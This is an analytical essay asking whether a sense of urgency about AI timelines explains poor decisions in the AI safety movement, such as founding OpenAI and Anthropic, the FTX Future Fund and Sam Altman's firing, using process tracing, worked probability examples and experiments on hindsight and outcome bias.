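# Was Urgency to Blame? Post-mortems of AI Safety Decisions from the Founding of OpenAI to the Firing of Sam Altman

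## The four decisions and what would show that urgency was to blame

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, donors, charities and companies who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction, and work to prevent it. It grew up alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Effective altruists look for problems that are "big in scale", "tractable" and "unfairly neglected", as *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, puts it. Many of them came to put the danger from AI at or near the top of their list.

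For years most funding for AI safety came from Open Philanthropy, which is backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 overview of the field, estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The most important laboratories for this report are OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. All three build the most capable systems they can, and each was founded at least partly out of concern about safety.

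People in the movement often talk as though time is running out. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) told donors that "now is a uniquely high-impact moment" to enter the field, and pointed out that many experts expect smarter-than-human systems within a decade. So when a decision by such people turns out badly, both critics and colleagues can readily offer the urgency explanation, which is that the decision went wrong because those who made it believed little time was left before dangerous AI. This claim is plausible, but it is also very easy to make, because people who think time is short made a large share of the field's decisions, including the good ones.

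### The four decisions

On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Critics say that founders who feared a race to build powerful AI added another competitor to it. According to a commenter under *What just happened*, a retrospective on the web forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the danger of powerful AI, has said "I did my crying in 2015". The commenter presumes that he meant the aftermath of OpenAI's founding.

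Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela had been vice-presidents at OpenAI, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine other OpenAI employees who joined them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment round that Anthropic (2021) announced in May, and Moskovitz took part. The complaint against Anthropic is much the same as the one against OpenAI, that a company with safety as its stated purpose competed on capability and so hastened what it feared.

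The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to give away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By that summer its small staff under Nick Beckstead had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. FTX collapsed in November. Some researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to pay their grants back, according to a Reuters report relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Critics say the fund spent too fast and checked too little, with some referring to its checks on grants and others to its checks on Bankman-Fried.

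On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive because, according to OpenAI (2023), he "was not consistently candid" with the directors. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Altman returned five days later, after staff and investors revolted. People disagree on whether the mistake was to fire him at all or to do it with so little preparation for the response.

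The four decisions had different kinds of timelines. A vote has a date, and each of the Future Fund's 262 grants and investments had its own timeline. The founding of a company has no obvious first day of deliberation, so it is harder to say whether anybody hurried.

### Haste, and what people mistake for it

"Urgency" covers several things that a careful critic would want to keep apart.

*Haste* is a short or incomplete decision process, whatever its cause. A committee that approves a budget without reading it so that it can break for lunch is acting hastily, even if its members have no particular beliefs about the future.

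*Tactical haste* means moving fast or in secret so that an opponent cannot react. From outside, it can look a lot like panic. For example, a shopkeeper who suspects her night manager of stealing counts the till unannounced, because advance notice would ruin the count. She would do the same whether she expected the shop to last one year or forty.

*Race fear* is the fear that another developer will build powerful AI first and handle it badly. A family acts on a similar fear when it buys a neighboring field it does not want in order to keep a quarry firm from buying it.

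*AI timelines* are beliefs about how soon AI will match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Such beliefs can give someone a deadline without a rival or an opponent, like a man who carries his furniture upstairs on Wednesday because he expects the river to flood on Friday.

People can fear losing a race to human-level AI without expecting it soon, more easily than the usual talk about urgency suggests. OpenAI's founding announcement called it "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach", and in the next sentence argued that a leading research institution with good priorities should be there when it did. Someone who expected that to take fifty years could hold the same view. In practice the two beliefs tend to occur together, because anyone who thinks a rival is nearly there must also think the date is near, and evidence for one is often some evidence for the other.

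A belief about timelines can also be a premise of a decision. A donor might spend six careful months on a plan that assumes human-level AI is ten years away. If that forecast is wrong, the plan may be wrong too, but nobody rushed, and advice to slow down would not have helped. Critics sometimes call this urgency as well, and the word can be used that broadly, but the remedy would be better forecasting.

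### Four questions

Social scientists who want to explain a single event, with no large sample to lean on, have a method called process tracing. It can help an analyst establish, as Mahoney puts it, that an initial event took place, that an outcome followed, and that the one caused the other. Applied to the urgency explanation, and with a check for rivals added, this comes to four questions:

1. Was the process in fact short?
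2. Did a belief about AI timelines or danger make it short?
3. Would a slower process probably have chosen differently?
4. Does a rival explanation predict the same facts equally well?

If urgency was to blame, the decision must have been made in a short time. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, calls this kind of condition a hoop test, meaning that failing it rules an explanation out but passing it gives the explanation little support. Applying the test requires a standard of comparison (how long do similar bodies take over similar decisions?) and a starting point. The firing of Altman shows how much the starting point matters. The board claimed a "deliberative review process" in its announcement. Sutskever later testified, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that the process "was rushed". Yet he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for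 about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A short process can follow a long period of concern, so a critic has to specify which of the two was too short.

Showing what caused the shortness requires different evidence. A decision-maker's belief in short timelines is weak evidence, which process tracers call a "straw in the wind". So many people in this field hold that belief that it fits many explanations besides urgency. A message written before the decision, in which someone proposes to skip a step because AI is coming soon, would be much stronger evidence, which process tracers call a "smoking gun". The absence of such a message proves little, because people do not write down all their reasons.

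Post-mortems tend to skip the counterfactual question of whether more time would have changed the decision. To answer it, a critic has to name the step that haste cut out, say what that step would have revealed, and show that the people involved would have acted on it. The answer can only be probable, because nobody can observe what would have happened. Knowing the outcome also biases the answer, because people overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias) and judge a decision by its result instead of by what its makers knew (outcome bias).

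Three rival explanations to urgency come up often in discussions of the movement's mistakes. *Insularity* is reliance on a small, like-minded circle for ideas, staff and advice. *Deference* is adopting the views of trusted people without checking their reasons. *Inexperience* in governance means that the people in charge had seldom sat on a board or run an institution before.

Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, developed a procedure for weighing competing explanations. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he has the analyst first list the possible explanations, ideally with colleagues of different outlooks, because people are "rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities". The analyst then draws up a matrix, which the US National Academies describe as having a row for each piece of data and a column for each hypothesis. The analyst uses it to ask which pieces of data are diagnostic,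 meaning that they help to tell the hypotheses apart.

A little arithmetic makes the idea of diagnosticity exact. The weight of a fact, as between two explanations, is the ratio

P(fact, if urgency was the cause) ÷ P(fact, if the rival was the cause).

Suppose, using invented figures, that six in ten boards that believe time is short would dismiss a chief executive within a month of first discussing it, and that six in ten inexperienced boards would do the same. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so a quick dismissal favours neither urgency nor inexperience as the explanation. Suppose also that half of the boards that felt urgency about AI would leave behind a message about it, against one in ten of the merely inexperienced boards. Finding such a message has a ratio of 5, and moves someone who began at even odds to five to one for urgency. Nobody has real figures for AI safety organisations, but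 the exercise can stop a critic from counting speed itself as evidence about the reason for it.

Rival explanations can both be partly right. For example, an inexperienced board might feel time pressure more than an experienced one. But urgency can be mainly to blame only if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3 are all yes. A yes to question 4 leaves open whether urgency was mainly to blame.

### A hire in two days

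In a hypothetical case, a small AI safety charity hires a research director in two days. He does the job badly, and within a year half of his team has resigned. The founder often says that dangerous AI is five years away. A trustee concludes that she hired him in a panic.

The hiring process was certainly short. The charity spent six to nine weeks on each of its previous three senior hires, but this time the founder held one interview and didn't phone any referees. So far, the evidence supports the trustee's view.

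But suppose the candidate had to answer a bank's offer by Friday. The founder hurried to beat the bank, and she would have hurried just as much if her organization had nothing to do with AI. The trustee's explanation passes the first question because the haste was real, but it fails the second because her views on AI didn't cause it.

Suppose the bank were not involved. On the Monday the founder writes to a colleague that they cannot spend six weeks on a hire when they may only have five years. She skips a second interview and calls to three referees. When the trustee calls the referees a year later, all three still praise the man warmly. The only other applicant had already withdrawn, and the founder would not have left the post empty. Six weeks would very likely have ended in the same appointment, so the trustee cannot blame the haste for the result, even though he has very strong written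 evidence of what caused it.

His explanation survives this far only if one of the referees knew that an earlier team had walked out and was willing to mention it. Even then, urgency cannot explain how the founder hired an accountant years earlier, when she ran a bakery and had never thought about AI. She hired him over a single coffee because a friend vouched for him. If a friend also vouched for the research director, deference predicts the two-day hire about as well as urgency does, and it also explains the accountant's.

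### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Emails from the time are the best evidence of motive, because the writers did not yet know how things would turn out. They are also slanted, because people write emails to persuade the recipient, and a party to a lawsuit often chose which ones became public. Founders' later recollections can supply reasons that nobody wrote down, but by then the founders know the outcome and usually have a company or a reputation to defend.

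A funder's published records are a good source for counts, sums and durations. The Future Fund ran a regranting programme. Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget from which they recommend or make grants for a funder, and *Announcing the Future Fund’s regranting program* described these people as "independent part-time grantmakers". The fund's staff typically reviewed a regrantor's submission within 72 hours. That figure is direct evidence of whether the process was short, but hardly any evidence of why. Press reports are a weaker source, even on simple matters such as dates. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that the fund's staff resigned in an open letter on Thursday 10 November 2022, while the Reuters account that ABI relayed dates the announcement to the 11th.

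Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying, and lawyers can ask them follow-up questions. When OpenAI's counsel asked Sutskever why the process had been rushed, he answered that it was "because the board was inexperienced", which directly addresses the cause and does not mention timelines. But this is one participant's opinion, given nearly two years after the event, in answer to questions that lawyers chose for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The suit settled nothing about the board's conduct, because in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

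Interviews with insiders show what people in the field blame when nobody suggests a cause to them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts an open question about "big mistakes". Experts who didn't mention urgency may still think it was to blame, and any who did may not have been involved in the decision.

Experiments are the only source here in which researchers control the supposed cause. A psychologist can give one group ten minutes and another an hour, or tell half of the subjects how a story ended, and compare their judgements. This can show that time pressure or knowledge of the outcome changes how people judge, and roughly by how much under the study's conditions, but not that either affected OpenAI's board in November 2023.

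## The argument that a sense of emergency leads to bad decisions

The best case against urgency comes from people who work on AI safety. Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Several people had told her that they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she tried to work out when that makes sense.

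Her answer depends partly on how long the emergency lasts. People can get more done now by borrowing from the future, for example by skipping sleep, running up credit card debt or calling in favours. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may do well to stay up all night, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally. Her answer also depends on how well people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she pays the mortgage can sensibly work long hours at a mind-dulling job, because she knows the money will solve the problem. Salamon argues that people who don't know what will solve their problem should mostly keep what is useful for many problems, such as technical skill, friendships and time to think. This applies even if the problem is grave and the deadline close, because those things are more likely to help than whatever people would give them up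 for.

Salamon thinks nobody has a good map of how to make AI safe. She would not be surprised if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years, or in more than thirty, and she wrote that her conclusion depends more on the poor maps than on the timescale. This makes her argument stronger than a complaint about panic, because it could hold even if the people who expect dangerous AI soon are right.

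Elias Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, adds that people who try to improve the long-term future often don't know whether they are helping or harming. A badly designed regulation can make things worse, and safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. They therefore need to watch their own reasoning closely. Schmied thinks that pushing very hard prevents this, because people distort the evidence to justify their goal and are less able to step back and reconsider. His support for this psychological claim is a footnote, where he calls it "well-known in psychology" and says that an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote the sentence.

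One reader replied that a group can reason well even if its members don't, as a court can reach a sound verdict after hearing two biased lawyers. Schmied answered that a business with false beliefs about its market eventually fails, whereas nobody gets feedback on their effect on the distant future. That seems right, and it matters for the urgency explanation because, without feedback, people can't easily make up later for a check they skipped before a decision.

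### From a short deadline to a bad decision

Salamon and Schmied give general reasons to distrust a sense of emergency. To explain a particular mistake, a critic needs a chain of steps that leads from the belief to the harm. The following chain combines suggestions from several people, none of whom sets out the whole of it:

1. People believe that little time is left before dangerous AI.
2. They consider fewer options.
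3. They skip checks.
4. They trust whoever is at hand.
5. They excuse the harm by pointing to the stakes.

Some people in the movement certainly held the belief, but it is less clear how many did, and when. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recalled a period a few years earlier when it was an open question whether to encourage people to get PhDs in machine learning, since by the time they graduated "it might be too late". He warned that his memory might be exaggerated. A colleague in the same thread could not recall anyone seriously suggesting this. Another participant had heard it, and wondered whether the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe differed. A critic therefore has to show what the people who made the decision believed, and can't assume that "the movement" was in a hurry in a given year.

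Some critics object to the forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is imminent. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) complains that people who fear AI "rarely advance concrete arguments for any particular timelines". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that talk of imminent AGI backfired when governments started to believe it and tried to seize the technology. Neither objection establishes whether anyone rushed.

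There is better support for the claim that believing timelines are short narrows the options people consider. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a LessWrong discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay, one commenter describes raising human intelligence enhancement with more than five funders in or near the movement, in the hope that biologically enhanced people could solve problems that today's researchers can't. The commenter says every funder replied along the lines of "eh, doesn't matter, timelines short". This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it does connect the belief to a discarded option. The funders may still have been right, because a project that needs decades deserves little of their money if AI is only a few years away.

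The narrowing may also have an emotional side. A reader who reviewed Salamon's post admitted being drawn to emergencies because in them "all the moves are forced moves". In a fire, for example, there are no awkward trade-offs to weigh. On a larger scale, *Yarrow's Quick takes* complains that AGI has crowded out the other subjects that effective altruists used to discuss. But a movement can also narrow its focus after careful thought, so that complaint is weaker evidence of haste.

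Proponents mostly rely on general psychology to support the claim that urgency makes people skip checks. In a comment under her post, Salamon says she has been told that rushed people are more prone to most biases and that con artists exploit this. Garfinkel comes closer to offering a specific case. 80,000 Hours (2020), a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, said that the arguments for working on AI had motivated millions of dollars of giving and many career changes. Garfinkel thought these arguments had received too little scrutiny. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he told the charity that he would want them to be "much more sussed out" before urging people to switch careers.

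But haste doesn't explain this case well. Garfinkel pointed out that many of the later counter-arguments could have appeared more than a decade earlier, and that some did. The community had years to examine its main arguments and left them under-examined. Garfinkel was unsure what had gone wrong, but thought people had deferred too much.

The best anecdote in these discussions suggests that people trusted others first and came to feel urgency as a result. The colleague who disputed Garfinkel's memory of the PhD question did remember bizarre deference in 2016 and 2017, when people pored over second-hand remarks. One rumour was that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", but it was unclear who these people were or how short their timelines were. If this was common, deference explains both the urgency and some of the mistakes. The reverse, that shortage of time makes people trust whoever is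 at hand, sounds plausible, since a person with no time to check a stranger will turn to a friend, but nobody in these discussions really argues for it.

The idea that people excuse harm by pointing to the stakes rests on recollections too. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leaders in the LessWrong community why they expected their campaign about the danger of AI to help, when it could inspire people to build AI faster. One of them ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Both conceded that the campaign might well make things worse, and neither argued that the benefits outweighed the risk. Landau-Taylor wrote this down twelve years later, as a critic. Even if his memory is accurate, it isn't clear that time pressure influenced their answers. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake can excuse a great deal of harm even if they expect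 it to be fifty years away, and Landau-Taylor himself says that the movement's sharpest thinkers are not strongly committed to short timelines.

Salamon's own confession has a similar complication. She writes that in 2009 she told herself it was "okay to cut corners" because she would have to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, after which she would be a negligible part of a much larger field. Her horizon was short because she expected more colleagues to arrive.

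### The charge that the movement was too slow

Others in the movement fear that they are doing too little, too late. In April 2023 Yanni Kyriacos asked forum readers, in *Imagine AGI killed us all in three years*, what the biggest mistakes would have been. He spent about a tenth of his time on AI safety and thought that, in that scenario, he should probably have committed his life to it. Greg Colbourn named the failure to push as hard as possible for a global moratorium. niplav regretted not moving fast enough into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

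None of the people who answered mentioned rushing, but the question made that unlikely, because any slow project looks negligent to someone who has just imagined the world ending in three years. If Kyriacos had asked them to imagine the year 2060, with no AGI and a movement that had become a joke, they would probably have had different regrets. A close deadline is also a reason to hurry only with work that can help before it arrives. Derek Shiller wrote in his reply that if AI could kill everyone within three years, no feasible amount of extra interpretability research would prevent it.

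There is better support for the charge of timidity than that thought experiment. Rob Bensinger, replying to Salamon, said that a lot of people probably need to hear something closer to the opposite of her advice, because they ask too little of themselves. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went further in the same thread. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. He thought it might be best for them to try the 60 hours and quit the field if they burn out, especially if many more people will soon want to do the work, though he said he was very unsure of this.

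Salamon replied that she would agree if one engineering project were all that mattered for AI safety and a person's contribution to it mattered for only a year or two. She denied that either was true. So they disagree mainly about whether AI safety is in that situation, and less about whether hurrying is ever right.

Waiting has drawbacks in politics as well. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), Shakeel Hashim discussed whether safety advocates should support an imperfect US federal bill or hope that a Democratic Congress would pass a better one. Because he thinks regulation is urgent, he warned that the lost time could be "a very expensive price to pay". A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* worried that too much modesty about short timelines would lose the movement its influence in the "10%+ of worlds where it really matters", which implies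 that it can be right to act on short timelines even if they will probably turn out to be wrong.

### When a rushed decision is the right one

A small calculation with invented figures shows how this can work. A research group wants to propose a safety rule to a government that is drafting a law. It can write the proposal in a week, with a 60% chance that the rule is sound, or take three months and raise the chance to 90%. A sound rule is worth 100 units if it arrives before officials settle the text. An unsound one does 20 units of harm, and a late one has no effect. The one-week proposal will certainly arrive in time. Let *q* be the chance that officials settle the text before the three months are up. The expected values are:

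Quick: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52

Careful: (1 − *q*) × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20) = (1 − *q*) × 88

The quick proposal is better whenever *q* is above about 0.41. If *q* is 0.5, the careful proposal is worth only 44, so the group should hurry, even though hurrying makes it four times as likely to propose a bad rule. About four in ten groups that rightly hurried in this way would produce a bad rule, and a critic who studied only those groups might well conclude that hurrying was the mistake.

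The result depends heavily on how much harm an unsound rule does. If it does 100 units of harm instead of 20, the quick proposal is worth 20 and the careful one is worth (1 − *q*) × 80, so hurrying is better only if *q* is above 0.75. If it does 150, the quick proposal is worth nothing on average. Schmied's worry about doing harm without knowing it is relevant here because people who underestimate the harm they could do will hurry too often, even if they are right about the deadline.

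The group will also hurry too often if it overestimates *q*. Suppose the group believes *q* is 0.5 when *q* is really 0.1. The careful proposal would then have been worth about 79, and the group has given up 27 units by hurrying.

The relevant deadline is the decision's own, which can be much nearer or further off than the arrival of powerful AI. Take the charity founder from the earlier hypothetical, who thought she might have only five years and so hired a research director in two days. Suppose that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 260 weeks. The chance that it arrives during a six-week search is 6 ÷ 260, or about 2.3%, which is a poor reason to skip three phone calls to referees.

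But delays add up. Forty searches of six weeks each, one after another, would use up 240 of her 260 weeks. So a person with short timelines has good reason to speed up routine decisions while still taking care over those that are hard to reverse.

Checks can also wait until later. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in *Useful vices for wicked problems* that he used to ask colleagues whether they wanted to spend another 100 hours on a question or write down their best guess and move on. Sometimes they chose the 100 hours. GiveWell listed the open questions at the end of each report and, he thinks, got to nearly all of them over the years. This works for a report, which its writers can revise, but it would work much less well for founding a company or dismissing a chief executive.

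### What to look for in the record

If belief in short timelines caused the haste, the same people should decide faster after their timelines shorten, and more slowly about matters unrelated to AI. The Future Fund may allow the second comparison, because it also paid for work on other causes, such as preventing pandemics. If it handled those grants just as fast, AI timelines are a poor explanation of its speed.

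Decisive evidence of urgency would be a message in which someone skips a step because few years are left. A message about founding OpenAI that names only a feared competitor would instead be evidence of race fear. Evidence that the directors kept their plan to fire Altman secret so that he could not respond would point to tactical haste. If urgency was to blame, there should also be evidence that someone proposed slower options and others dismissed them for lack of time, as the funders reportedly dismissed intelligence enhancement.

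Landau-Taylor criticises people who want to slow down AI development for never explaining how going slower would lead to more care. Anyone who blames haste for a bad decision should likewise explain how more time would have led to a more careful one.

In Salamon's version of the argument, the trouble is mainly that nobody knows what makes AI safer. If so, careful decisions should often have gone wrong too. Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) says that efforts to reduce the risk from AI seem to have "backfired fairly often", and suggests that actions are more likely to backfire when they get in the way of what other people want. Even six months of deliberation might not reveal such a conflict if everyone involved shares the same plan. To separate the effect of haste from these other causes, a critic would have to compare slow decisions with fast ones, including those that turned out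 well.

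## What experiments show about judging decisions after the outcome is known

A critic who compares fast decisions with slow ones usually knows how each turned out. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how that knowledge affects judgement, mostly by giving several groups the same story with different endings.

### How likely the ending seems

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reported the first experiments on hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff gave 367 students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on their own mountains, and the British officers learned caution only after several defeats. Students estimated the chances of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace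 settlement. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a sentence that gave one of the endings, a different one for each group, as what had really happened, so three of the groups were told something false.

In one run of the experiment, students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among students who didn't know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the stories, and the estimate was higher among students who had been given the ending in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

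The ending also changed which facts students thought important. They rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. The officers' hard-won caution scored 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. This is a serious problem for post-mortems, which are made up mostly of facts their writers thought relevant. A critic who knows that OpenAI's staff revolted after the board fired Altman will notice earlier signs of their loyalty to him, and may pass over signs that they would have accepted the firing.

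People find it very hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and another 94 to guess the answers of students who didn't know. The supposed outcome still raised the estimates, by 9.2 points in the first group and 8.7 in the second.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In early 1972 Fischhoff and a colleague had people predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked months later, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened. Nir and Far's *Hindsight Bias*, a web article, cites a similar finding about 705 entrepreneurs whose start-ups failed. Before the failure, 77.3% expected success, but afterwards only 58% said they had. Founders' recollections of what they expected therefore need checking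 against something they wrote at the time.

### How good the decision seems

Hindsight bias is about how likely a result looked. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked whether people also rate a decision lower because it ended badly, even when they know the exact odds. In one story, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty American undergraduates rated the quality of the thinking behind this decision and 14 others on a scale from −3 to 3. The physician scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died from it.

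The experimenters asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Monetary gambles gave the same result. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. Gambling scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 if he later learned that the gamble would have failed, and 9.3 if it would have paid off. So people judge a decision partly by how the rejected option would have turned out.

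In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, students were more willing to rely on a classmate who made a mistake and won than on one who chose correctly and lost. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red and half black, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate draws red from the unknown deck, switches to the ordinary one, and wins. Switching is a slight mistake, because the red card is evidence that the unknown deck is rich in red. In another version, the classmate draws black from the unknown deck, correctly switches, and loses. The students then said how willing they were to let the classmate choose for them again. After the lucky mistake, 13 became more willing and 1 less. After the unlucky but correct choice, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

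### Do the findings hold up?

A much larger study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), also found outcome bias. It repeated the bypass story with 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one ending. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected any data. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. Dividing the difference between those averages by the typical spread of individual answers gives an effect size, *d*, of 1.10. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone who read about the success would rate the decision higher than someone who read about the death about 78% of the time. When the patient made the decision himself, *d* was 0.77.

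Some of this gap may come from people who think outcomes should count. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, participants averaged above 4 on a five-point scale. But the 44 who said it should not count also showed the bias (*d* = 0.64). Because that group was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

Aiyer and colleagues had no group that read the story without an ending, so their results don't show whether failure lowers ratings or success raises them. The distinction matters for judging the founding of Anthropic, because people still disagree about whether the result is good. An admirer of the company may overrate the original decision as much as a critic underrates it.

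Replications of hindsight bias have had more mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, with 890 people and found an average *d* of 0.60. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, preregistered a replication of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was only 0.12.

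Older meta-analyses give estimates in between. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or a *d* of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found a *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies. Only 12 of the 95 were unpublished, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so this average may be somewhat too high. Hindsight bias is probably real but modest. Outcome bias looks larger, although the best estimate of its size comes from one medical story.

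### What reduces the biases

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it. The AI safety movement has had such a warning in *Hindsight bias*, a LessWrong essay available on GreaterWrong that retells the Gurkha experiment, but people who have read it may still be prone to the bias.

Thinking about other possible outcomes works better. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues report that several researchers have neutralised the bias by prompting people to do this. But *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* reports that the size of the bias depends on how easily the alternatives come to mind. The exercise may therefore not help a critic who struggles to think of any. A critic judging Altman's firing could imagine that the staff had complained but kept working. A post-mortem of that version might barely mention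 the board's failure to prepare them.

There is less evidence on how to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others, who reduced it by drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a judgment.

### When a bad result is fair evidence

A critic can consider how a decision turned out. Baron and Hershey accept that when people know only that something went badly, a bad decision is a reasonable first guess. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew.

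The size of the update depends on how much more often bad results follow poor decisions than good ones. Suppose a critic starts with a probability of 0.5 that a decision was poor. Suppose also that a bad result follows poor decisions 60% of the time and good ones 30% of the time. If the result is bad, then

P(poor, given a bad result) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The critic should now think the decision was probably poor, but there is still one chance in three that it was good. If good and poor decisions were equally likely to lead to a bad result, the probability should stay at 0.5. This is true of the bypass story, where readers already know everything the physician knew, including the 8% risk, so they learn nothing more about the physician's thinking from the patient's death.

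A critic can also easily count the same failure twice. Suppose the critic has moved to 0.67, then rereads the minutes of the meeting and now finds them full of warning signs. If the critic gives this impression the same two-to-one weight as the failure itself, the odds double from 2:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises to 0.8. But if the minutes look damning only because the critic knows the outcome, they are not new evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.67.

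Even a well-founded 0.67 is only a probability that the decision was poor. It doesn't show that urgency was the reason.

People can also learn about the world from an outcome that doesn't reflect on anyone's judgement. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. After another Gurkha victory, the judge can properly put the Gurkhas' chances above 50% next time. Similarly, a charity may have learned from the collapse of FTX that cryptocurrency fortunes are more fragile than it thought, but that doesn't mean everyone who accepted such money in 2022 reasoned badly.

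### The decisions nobody investigates

Even an unbiased critic could be misled by the choice of cases. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. Post-mortems are almost by definition about failures, so they leave out hasty decisions that went well.

If a field makes 100 large decisions, 80 fast and 20 slow, and a quarter of each kind go badly, haste makes no difference to the failure rate. Fast decisions account for 20 of the 25 failures and 60 of the 75 successes, which is 80% of each. But someone who reads a post-mortem of every failure will find haste in 80% of them, and may well blame it.

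If only 10% of the slow decisions had gone badly, haste would actually be harmful, and 20 of the 22 failures in the post-mortems, or 91%, would be fast decisions. A reader who sees only the failures can't interpret either the 80% or the 91% without knowing how common fast decisions are across the field.

Failures caused by slowness are also easier to overlook. If the research group from the earlier example takes the careful route and misses its deadline, nothing collapses, nobody resigns, and probably nobody writes a post-mortem.

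### How to read a post-mortem

The most valuable evidence is a warning written before the outcome, as some people wrote about FTX, because hindsight can't have shaped it. Its value still depends on how specific it was and how many similar warnings proved wrong. Any large donor or ambitious company attracts doubters, so if something goes wrong, a few of them will seem to have predicted it.

A reader should also work out what the decision-makers knew, and what else they could have found out before they had to decide. The charity founder who hired a research director in two days could have phoned the director's three referees, so it is fair to ask what they would have told her. But she shouldn't be blamed for failing to foresee a quarrel that began six months later over something no referee knew about.

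Readers also need a comparison with similar decisions that went well. If a post-mortem blames the Future Fund's speed for a bad grant, they need to know how the fund's other quick grants did and how often slower funders made the same sort of mistake. Without those figures, they can't tell whether speed was to blame.

### Biased critics can be right

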